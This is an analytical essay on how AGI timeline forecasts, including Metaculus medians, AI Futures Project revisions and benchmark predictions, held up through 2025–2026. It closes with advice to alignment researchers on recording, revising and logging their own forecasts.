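Smaller and more closely involved groups did not expect this either. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most of its members, gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

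### Forecasts for 2025

People who had already moved to early dates did better. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked for forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of the year, and 421 people responded. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the outcomes on five benchmarks related to AI research:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
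| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some forecasts predicted a smaller rise than the starting scores suggest. OpenAI's o3 model raised scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench around the time of the survey, and many respondents knew this. Even so, the median forecast was very close on two benchmarks, a little high on one and too low on the other two. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on it.

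These forecasters were not typical, since most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. If the excitement of 2023 had led people like these to expect too much from AI in the short run, the 2025 scores should have fallen well below their forecasts, but only the SWE-bench score did.

The survey's respondents were less accurate outside benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure, as the more optimistic respondents might have done, gives only $19.2 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem,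 expecting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%.

Respondents had mixed results forecasting OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They put the chance of a higher rating at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The respondents would have scored slightly better by saying 50% each time, but three related questions are far too few to judge them by.

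### Todd's review of the next 18 months

Todd's October 2026 review of forecasts from early 2025 onwards found that the general public had underestimated progress about as badly as superforecasters. The main comparisons come from the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
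| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

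Epoch AI's figures confirm the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025. They also make Todd's phrase "almost everyone" seem too strong. In August 2025, Todd expected a score of 32% by the end of 2026, while AI Digest's respondents had correctly expected 40% by the end of 2025.

The revenue figures are less certain. Axios reported in October 2026 that a widely quoted figure for OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion too high because it included the full value of sales through partners, which is how Anthropic counts its own partner sales. A revenue forecast that was too low under one accounting method may therefore be about right under another.

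The misses also share a cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and at the start of 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number between the two trends. Suppose a benchmark would reach 30% on the old trend and 90% on the new one, and both seem equally likely. A forecast of 60% is reasonable, but it will be 30 points off whichever trend holds, and similar forecasts for other benchmarks that follow the same trend will miss in the same direction. The fast trend held, so these forecasts repeatedly came out too slow. The five rows of the table are therefore much weaker evidence that people react too little to news than five independent misses would be.

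Todd also found errors of reasoning, such as thinking about benchmark scores in percentage points. If scores tend to double in a fixed time, a benchmark that has just gone from 2% to 4% is improving as fast as one going from 10% to 20%, and forecasters who expect it to gain another two points will soon be too low.

In Todd's judgement, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic overall, and only slightly. Readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18. This rule of thumb is based on loosely worded public statements, so it can't be turned into anything like a Brier score. According to 80,000 Hours, the leaders were saying in early 2025 that AGI would arrive in two to five years. If the same rule held over longer periods, which nobody has tested, AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2040.

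### Predictions that came too early

The clearest early miss is a Metaculus forecast from spring 2023, when users expected weakly general AI by January 2026. The question was still open in 2026, with a median of September 2027. Before ChatGPT, the median had been 2028. If the question resolves close to September 2027, the pre-ChatGPT forecast will have been more accurate than the spring 2023 one.

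This is the best evidence among checkable forecasts that Metaculus users overreacted, but it is not very strong. Even a well-calibrated forecaster's median date should pass without the event half the time. The question also has awkward rules, such as the limit on SAT exams in the training data, which a company training a chatbot has no reason to follow. The question may resolve late because nobody has built and tested a system to fit the rules, even though AI has the abilities they were meant to measure.

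Metaculus users have a fairly good record on shorter-term questions about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that they and Jacob Steinhardt were the best calibrated in Steinhardt's forecasting contest on benchmark scores. Alexander cites a less favorable analysis of 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions, in which Metaculus forecasts beat a simple statistical formula by an average of 1.25 points overall but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI.

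AI has also progressed more slowly than forecast in physical skills and games. In 2016, AI researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well as a person by about 2021 and to win at Angry Birds by 2020. It had done neither when Alexander checked. Levermore found that, across the survey, AI was ahead of the forecasts in writing and programming but behind in robotics and games. People who decided after ChatGPT that AI would improve at everything as quickly as it had at text would probably have overreacted about robots, which the harder Metaculus question requires.

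Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a deliberately fast scenario. But the scenario was too slow on how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

### Do benchmarks measure progress towards AGI?

Benchmarks are easy to check because their tasks have clear answers, but that may also make them a poor guide to other work. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give fast feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Companies also train their models to do well on popular tests. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models are becoming impressive as fast as people who expect AGI soon predict, but useful only as fast as people who expect it later predict.

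In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also think AI's effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. Economic data so far are consistent with this. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

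Two predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* show the contrast on a small scale. The cautious one was that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad, after every model had failed on the corresponding problem the year before. Several systems got a perfect score. The ambitious one was that AI could turn a one-paragraph request into a text adventure with at least ten hours of play, as good as a game the author admired. No system had managed it. An olympiad proof is right or wrong, but there is no simple test for whether a game stays interesting for hours.

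However, AI has also improved quickly at work that people have to judge. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about four doublings in 13 months.

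AI still fails at most projects, and in Anthropic's comparison two other leading models score only about 21%. Freelance projects also have a written brief and a definite end, which many jobs lack. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is improving only at tests with answer keys.

Whether the gap between AI performance on checkable and open-ended work is growing depends on how we measure it. In late 2025, the best scores were about 41% on FrontierMath and 2.5% on the freelance projects. A year later they were 94% and 41%, so the gap had widened from about 38 percentage points to 53. But the ratio of the odds of success on FrontierMath to those on the freelance projects fell slightly, from about 27 to 22. The comparison is crude because benchmark designers decide how hard their tests are, but it suggests that both kinds of ability grew quickly.

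We also can't tell who has the right date for AGI from how accurately they forecast benchmarks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected it later. Similarly, participants in the 2022 tournament who did well on the resolved questions had much the same views on the long-term risks from AI as other participants.

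A more direct comparison will be possible in 2030, because the tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about superintelligence, would affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI specialists 9%.

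## Did later revisions continue the shift or reverse it?

The median Metaculus date for general AI has moved back and forth since spring 2023, and in the second half of 2026 it was only 11 months earlier than it had been just after GPT-4. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later by three or four years during 2025, then earlier again in 2026.

### The revision test

Economists measure underreaction and overreaction in a series of revised forecasts with a regression from Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko's *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015):

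outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

The left side is the error that remains after a revision. If forecasters respond correctly, the revision doesn't help predict the error, so b is zero. A positive b indicates underreaction and a negative b indicates overreaction. Suppose a forecaster raises an inflation forecast from 2% to 3%, and a is zero. On average, inflation will turn out to be 3.5% if b is 0.5, and 2.5% if b is −0.5.

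Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a b of about 1.2 for the average of professional forecasts of US inflation, which is a large underreaction. Pedro Bordalo and three co-authors then ran the regression on individual forecasters in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020). For most of the economic series they studied, individuals overreacted even though the average forecast underreacted.

Both can be true because forecasters see different evidence. For example, a large panel might be estimating how many months earlier a new training method will bring some milestone. Such methods typically shift the date by about ten months in either direction, and each member's impression of the new method is also wrong by about ten months, independently of the others. Each impression is half signal and half noise, so members should move their estimates by half of what it suggests, but in this example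 they all move by 70%.

If the true shift is ten months, a member whose impression is 20 months will move their forecast by 14, when ten would have been right. The errors in members' impressions cancel out across the panel, so the average impression is ten months and the average forecast moves only seven. In this example, b is about −0.3 for individuals and +0.4 for the average. If members had correctly moved by half of their impressions, the average forecast would have moved only five months and b for the average would have been 1, even though no one made a mistake.

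So if the Metaculus median had kept moving earlier for years after GPT-4, that would not have shown that individual users underreacted. But Metaculus users mostly read the same public news. If a chatbot's fluency led them all to move their forecasts too far, their errors would not cancel, and the median would overreact as much as they did.

We don't yet know when AGI will arrive, but the regression can use a later forecast in place of the outcome. A rational forecaster's last change in probability should not predict the next one (the martingale property), so repeated changes in one direction hint at underreaction, and frequent reversals hint at overreaction. Median dates allow only a rough version of this test, since the passage of time can also shift them.

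### Metaculus after spring 2023

These readings come from stored copies of the general AI question. The first row is The Decoder's 2023 figure, and the March 2026 copy comes from Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

| Date of reading | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Wait until the median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| About April 2023 | October 2031 | – | 8.5 years |
| 22 December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027–April 2043 | 7.0 years |
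| 22 February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026–April 2038 | 5.1 years |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028–June 2045 | 7.6 years |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | – | 6.5 years |
| July or October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028–October 2036 | 4.0–4.3 years |

Metaculus's April 2030 median dates from February 2025, when the question had 1,499 forecasters. It had about 1,900 in the latest copy.

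Longterm Wiki's *AI Timelines* gives a simpler, commonly repeated version of this history, with the median at July 2031 at the start of 2025. The site's own source check found only partial support for that entry, but the date is plausible because the median must have passed July 2031 as it moved from January 2032 to April 2030. By late February 2026 the median was reportedly April 2033, 21 months later than July 2031.

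Much of that delay could have happened without bad news about AI. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, the median date moves one month later for every month that passes without AGI. About 13 months passed between the two readings, so elapsed time could account for 13 of the 21 months of delay, but not the other eight.

However, the answer depends heavily on the starting point. The median moved 17 months later over the ten months from December 2024 to October 2025, but 38 months later over the eight months from February to October 2025. Elapsed time would explain only about a fifth of the second shift. February 2025 came shortly after OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. Users may have overreacted to those models, but new people also kept joining the question, which may account for some of the movement.

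By October 2025, when the median was at its latest date in the table, it had moved 20 months later, reversing less than a fifth of its nine-year fall during the winter of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Thirty months had passed by then, so even a constant yearly chance of arrival should have moved the median later than that. If users had badly overreacted to ChatGPT and then corrected themselves, we would expect a larger reversal.

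We can also turn the readings into threshold probabilities, which are better suited to the test. If we spread the probability evenly between the published quartiles, the chance of general AI by early April 2030 was about:

- 40% in December 2024;
- 50% in February 2025;
- 33% in October 2025;
- 44% in the latest copy from 2026.

Each change was in the opposite direction to the one before, as we would expect from overreaction. But three changes give only two chances to reverse, and a forecast that moved up or down at random would reverse both times a quarter of the time. The total belief movement is about 0.05, far too little for the test of excess movement.

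### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes forecasts for several milestones, and its members' dates make sense only with the definitions attached:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world, if it had to do without one or the other.
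- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses this as its definition of AGI.

Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing *AI 2027*, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The report came out in April 2025. He and his co-author Eli Lifland later compiled their past medians for AGI in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. The last row below applies the shift of about 18 months that they reported in April 2026.

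| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before ChatGPT | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo worked together and followed the same news, but the revision test gives opposite results for them. Lifland's median fell another seven years over more than a year after January 2024, as it would if he had underreacted to GPT-4. Kokotajlo's dropped to 2027 in December 2022, around the time he joined OpenAI, but by the end of 2025 it was later than it had been before the drop, as it would be if he had overreacted. However, his expected wait until AGI was about four and a half years in December 2022 and just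 under five in January 2026, so the passage of time could account for nearly all of that reversal.

Forecasts moved later in 2025 partly because AI progress, though fast, was slower than forecasters had thought possible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. Actual horizons fell well short. Progress had still sped up, with horizons doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, but anyone who had expected a leap had a reason to move their date later. Kokotajlo broadly agreed with Greenblatt and moved his median to the end of 2029.

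Other changes came from the group's own modelling. Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 in July 2025 after corrections to the *AI 2027* model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. That December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

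The dates began to move earlier again in 2026:

| Forecaster | Automated Coder median, January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 80% range in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027–April 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027–October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027–January 2050 |

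Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explained the April revision mainly by faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo now thought they were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. If ten more doublings were needed, that change alone would bring the date forward by 15 months. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6, a new model, had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this would bring the date forward by about another six months.

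The first change is based on a measured trend, though with only a few months of new data. The second is closer to the gut reaction that Carlsmith described. An impressive model is a less obvious reason to revise an estimate of how much ability a job requires.

Small differences in the inputs also had large effects in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a forecast based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. He assumed that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months:

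- The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings.
- At five months each, that is 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

The same calculation would have given spring 2027 if he had used the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported and the three-and-a-half-month doubling time derived from their surveys. It would have given spring 2030 if he had used his lower bound for the current speed-up, 1.04, and his own doubling time. Well-informed people could disagree by three years over the date because they trusted different surveys.

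### The revision of November 2026

In the group's new update of 10 November 2026, every author expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slowed AI development much. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was a METR report on Anthropic, released five days earlier.

A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the investigation, examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR found that the combined benchmark score of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

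METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, the forecasters used the figure that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. When they reproduced the *AI 2027* scenario in their model, progress reached that speed around April 2027, five months later than METR's estimate implied for the real world.

Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of dating the Superhuman AI Researcher:

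| Method | Median or projected date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model runs in which AI speeds progress up by 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

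The last three methods leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late, but staff may also exaggerate how much AI helps them. The February date became later when the forecasters also required the model to match a smaller, 1.2-times speed-up in May.

They acknowledged that they had hurried to publish and that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would overturn the conclusion. They also acknowledged that they had not worked out why their earlier model was wrong. METR stated that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that would best help readers judge the main findings. The public data support the 1.9 figure much better than the 80% figure.

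This was a large revision. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also be able to do all the coding, so it can't arrive before an Automated Coder. In August, Lifland's forecast implied only about a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, if we spread the probability evenly between his 10% date and his median. His probability for the harder milestone therefore rose from at most about 20% to more than 50% in under three months. A rational forecaster who starts at 20% should see at most a 40% chance of ever reaching 50%.

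In August, Lifland concluded that he had been right in 2025 to forecast a later date than his model did. He again forecast a later date than his new model did, to allow for unknown mistakes, but by November even that model's dates looked too late.

### Overreaction or mixed news?

Most of these revisions look like reasonable responses to the mixed evidence that the forecasters cited. They moved their dates later when AI seemed to be speeding up research less than they had assumed, and earlier when METR estimated a larger speedup. Because they were extrapolating exponential growth, modest changes in the measured rate justified moving the dates by a year or more.

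The order of the revisions hints at underreaction, because they tended to continue in the same direction. Kokotajlo's forecast went from 2027 to 2030 and back. His last seven revisions since the start of 2025 were four in a row to later dates and then three in a row to earlier ones, counting whichever milestone the group was forecasting at the time. Five of the six revisions that followed another went in the same direction as the one before. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, at least five of the six would continue in the same direction about 11% of the time. The passage of time also makes a run of later dates more likely, so this is weak evidence.

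The November revision has the best claim to be an overreaction. The most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by that month. An observation that unlikely is a reason to distrust the model, but also a reason to distrust the observation. Suppose a forecaster really believed the 4%, and thought METR was eight times as likely to report such a figure if it was true:

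- Old odds: 4% against 96%, or 1 to 24.
- New odds: 8 to 24, a probability of 25%.

A forecaster who started at 15% and allowed for mistakes in the model would end at about 59%. So the case for the full revision depends on how little the group trusted its model before the report. The calculation behind the February 2027 date leaves out this step, because it keeps only the model runs that match METR's estimate and so treats the estimate as correct.

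Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought some people were overreacting to METR's report by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. But he also thought many of the revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster progress for months and people should have revised their forecasts then. Clara would have been late in the same way if she had ignored GPT-3.5 until ChatGPT came out.

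These forecasters also influenced one another. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2028 in early 2025 partly because of an argument Lifland was developing, and to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt. In August 2026 he chose a five-month doubling time partly out of deference to both of them. Lifland thinks his own forecast fell to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he spent time around people who expected AGI sooner.

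The METR report also influenced people outside the group. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, called it a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help or comments, and Lifland and colleagues used a simple model of Davidson's as one of their checks. If METR's guess of 80% is badly wrong, all of these forecasters will have moved too far, and their errors will count as one mistake because they share a source.

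The assumptions behind the forecasts also changed. Until August 2026, the group had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and members had assumed different things. From then on, all the forecasts assumed that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible. A forecaster who had previously allowed for a slowdown would therefore have had to give an earlier date, even without learning anything new about AI.

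Even a long, independent series of forecasts would be a poor test of the reaction to ChatGPT, because the revisions of 2025 and 2026 came after reasoning models, coding agents and measurements of AI's effect on research, none of which existed in March 2023.

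## How should alignment researchers update their timelines?

Alignment researchers should write down threshold probabilities under a fixed definition, decide in advance what the next major result would change, and review their forecasts often. They should change their projects much less often than their forecasts. Someone who had kept such a record since 2022 could now check how much ChatGPT surprised them, instead of relying on memory.

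### Record probabilities under one definition

A useful entry might read "AGI by the end of 2030, 24%; by the end of 2036, 60%", followed by a definition of AGI. A researcher who wants to know whether a four-year project will finish in time needs the probability that AGI arrives within four years, which a median date doesn't provide. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) breaks down one of Kokotajlo's forecasts by US presidential term. The forecast gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Because no term has more than a 35% chance, a plan that suited only the most likely one would probably be wrong.

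A forecaster who has to change the definition should give one forecast under the old version and one under the new, so that readers can tell how much of the shift comes from the wording rather than from new evidence about AI.

The definitions that are easiest to check may not describe what matters. Ord considers "AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs", but worries that forecasters will get stuck on the last 1%, which people may reserve for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships. He prefers to forecast AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A reader replied that people would argue for years about whether AI could take over yet. Both have a point, so researchers have reason to record forecasts for a checkable milestone they can learn from and a vaguer one they can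 plan around.

### Decide in advance what news would change

In October 2023, *Some of my predictable updates on AI* set out in advance how the performance of Gemini, a forthcoming Google model, should change AGI timelines. It expected Gemini to be about as good as GPT-4, and said a difference of more than ten percentage points in average score across many benchmarks would be surprising. A substantially better Gemini would justify slightly more confidence that AGI was coming soon, and a substantially worse one slightly less.

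A plan to update "slightly" is too vague, because almost any later change would fit it. A plan with numbers, such as "from 40% to 43%", is better and can be checked for consistency. For example, a researcher at 40% might plan to move to 50% if the next model is impressive and stay at 40% if it isn't, and think both outcomes are equally likely. The average of the two planned forecasts is 45%, so either today's forecast is too low or the researcher should plan to lower it after a disappointing model.

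People may be bad at this exercise, however. Under Bayes' rule, people should draw the same conclusion from a piece of evidence whether they imagine seeing it or actually see it. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) found in an experiment that people deviated more from Bayes' rule when the evidence was hypothetical, partly because it seemed less informative to them. If this applies to AI, researchers will plan updates that are too small. The forecaster who made the Gemini predictions also worried that committing to an update might make it harder to respond properly to unforeseen circumstances.

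A researcher can allow for both problems by starting from the planned number when the result arrives and changing it only for a reason they can write down. If they repeatedly update more than planned, either their planned updates are too small or impressive demonstrations sway them too much. Carlsmith would usually trust the later reaction, but a record of resolved forecasts is a better guide.

### How often should a forecast move?

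Thomas Kwa's case for frequent one-point revisions, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, applies to AGI by a fixed date as well as to catastrophe. Kwa imagines a forecaster who starts at 50% and moves one point up or down at a time, with equal chances, until reaching 0% or 100%:

- A rational forecaster's total belief movement equals, on average, the uncertainty they started with, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
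- Each one-point step adds 0.01² = 0.0001.
- The forecaster therefore needs an average of 0.25 ÷ 0.0001 = 2,500 steps.

Over ten years, that is nearly five steps a week. Kwa expects fewer in practice, because people don't all start at 50% and some news comes in bursts. He guesses that an ideal market price would move by at least a point in about half of all weeks.

The main objection, from a commenter called Lawrence, is that evidence may come in rare large jumps. If every step is ten points instead of one, the average number of steps falls from 2,500 to 25. The average can also be misleading. A forecaster who starts at 1% and moves a point at a time needs 99 steps on average, but half the time they reach zero on the first step and stop there.

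However, small steps remain common even when there are large jumps. If ten-point jumps supply half of the 0.25, there are 12 or 13 of them, and the other half takes 1,250 one-point steps, or more than two a week. Jumps would have to supply about 95% of the 0.25 before small steps became as rare as one a month. Share prices show a similar mixture. Kwa points out that the S&P 500 often moves 1% in a week, but moves 10% in a week only a couple of times a decade.

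Evidence about AI is probably mixed in this way. One participant in the discussion noted that even a major release can produce news for months. Benchmark scores come first, then people use the model, then developers find ways to get more out of it, and safety researchers study it. So Kwa seems to be right about people who learn a lot about AI every week, but people who read about it twice a year should expect larger and rarer changes to their timelines.

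Neither Kwa nor Lawrence recommends trying to update weekly, since that encourages people to fixate on individual news articles. The calculation is more useful as a rough check for overreaction. One reader noticed that their probability of catastrophe was moving by five percentage points every one to three weeks. They should have expected an average of about 100 changes of that size over ten years, or ten a year, so they concluded that they were updating too much.

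A monthly review, plus one after each major release, seems a sensible compromise. The most accurate tournament forecasters revised often, but smaller revisions wouldn't have made them more accurate, so a researcher with strong evidence should make a large revision. Concern for reputation can make that harder. *Updating my AI timelines* explains a substantial move to earlier dates, even though its author had offered bets against people who expected AI soon and felt seen as "a long AI timelines guy".

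Researchers may also have reason to pause before making a large update to their timelines. *Update more slowly* warns that even a careful Bayesian can go wrong if the true explanation isn't among those they are considering, and recommends reflecting for at least five minutes. After seeing a surprising benchmark score, a researcher could use that time to consider whether the test questions had leaked into the training data.

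### "Just update all the way"

Suppose a researcher's probability of AGI by 2036 has risen over successive quarters from 30% to 34%, then 38%, then 42%. Some people would advise the researcher to jump to wherever the trend is heading. The martingale property seems to support this advice.

The LessWrong post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* replies that beliefs can rationally drift slowly in one direction. Its example is someone who believes that AI will cause a catastrophe unless somebody solves alignment first, and that a solution could come at any time. With invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance of a solution within ten years, spread evenly over those years, and that catastrophe follows if none arrives.

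| Years without a solution | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 9 | 91% |

At the start, the probability has a 95% chance of rising to 53% in the first year and a 5% chance of falling to zero. The weighted average is 50%, so the forecaster is consistent. If they noticed the rise and jumped straight to 91%, they would be ignoring the solutions that could still arrive.

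AGI forecasts can drift upwards for the same reason. One reader of the post initially gave a 30% chance that language models would stop following their established trend of improvement. Someone with that view should raise their probability of AGI a little each time a new model stays on the trend, and lower it a lot if progress stalls.

The post accepts that people should sometimes update fully, such as when their doubts rest on one obstacle that then disappears. The same reader's "trip wire" of this kind was whether language models could learn mathematics, and Google's Minerva model set it off. Anyone who had expected AGI late only because of that obstacle should have shortened their timeline immediately.

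In other cases the right correction is to move back toward the earlier forecast. A commenter described hearing one person after another announce that they now believe something. Each announcement justifies a small update, but if they all rely on the same evidence, the updates can add up to too much. Updating further in the same direction would then make the error worse. Another commenter objected that nobody knows how far "all the way" is until the updates have stopped.

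The researcher therefore can't decide what to do from the trend alone, but they can ask what news would have lowered their forecast. If their forecast was 38% and they saw an 80% chance of it rising to 42% next quarter, they should also have seen a 20% chance of it falling to 22%. If they can name plausible news that would have caused such a fall, the drift may be fine. If they can't, they should have raised their forecast sooner, unless they were counting the same evidence repeatedly.

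In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives a different argument for large revisions. In the late 1990s he wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible. By 2001 he had begun to doubt his reasons for thinking it would be safe, but he could admit a 10% chance of having been wrong, then 20%, without feeling a shock big enough to make him start again. He added a contingency plan and still wanted to rush ahead. This is a good warning about plans but weaker as advice about probabilities, which may have risen gradually because the evidence accumulated gradually.

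### Log the reason for each revision

In April 2026, Kokotajlo shortened his AI timelines, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. *We need Git for AI Timelines* (2026) compares this explanation to a programmer describing a code change as "fixed stuff because it now works". The post proposes that forecasters store their forecasts in Git, which programmers use to record every change and the reason for it.

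A log should separate new evidence, new thinking and deference to other people, because different discoveries would undo each of them. The April revision by Kokotajlo and colleagues included all three:

| Type of reason | Example | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Newly tested models continued a fast trend | Later models fall below the trend |
| New thinking | Further analysis of existing data suggested faster growth | Someone finds a mistake in the analysis |
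| Deference | Researchers they respected at AI companies still expected automated AI research soon | Those researchers turn out to have relied on the same data |

When a forecaster changes their dates after more thought, readers can easily mistake the change for a response to new evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that update first placed their own forecasts between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After thinking more carefully, they moved to slightly later dates, though nothing about AI had changed, and admitted that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

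Rethinking a forecast also gives people a chance to steer it toward the answer they already believe. In August 2026, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project tried not to look at their model's results while choosing its inputs. They disclosed one exception, that Lifland had already seen the output of a simpler version. Other forecasters could follow the same rule and disclose any exceptions.

People don't always know why they changed their minds. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) asks forecasters to name the people they rely on. A commenter replied that it can be hard to tell when you are deferring to someone. When an expert gives technical reasons for expecting AGI soon, listeners may believe the reasons persuaded them when they are really trusting the expert. The expert may also have left out the counterarguments. It therefore helps to record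 each argument and who it came from.

Logging also takes effort. In response to the Git proposal, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project offered to consider more frequent updates but was wary of committing to something that might "prove to be a pain". One line per revision is probably enough for most people.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Clarke suspected that most beliefs about timelines in the AI safety community came from the same ten or so people. If so, members who compare forecasts will think they have much more evidence than they do.

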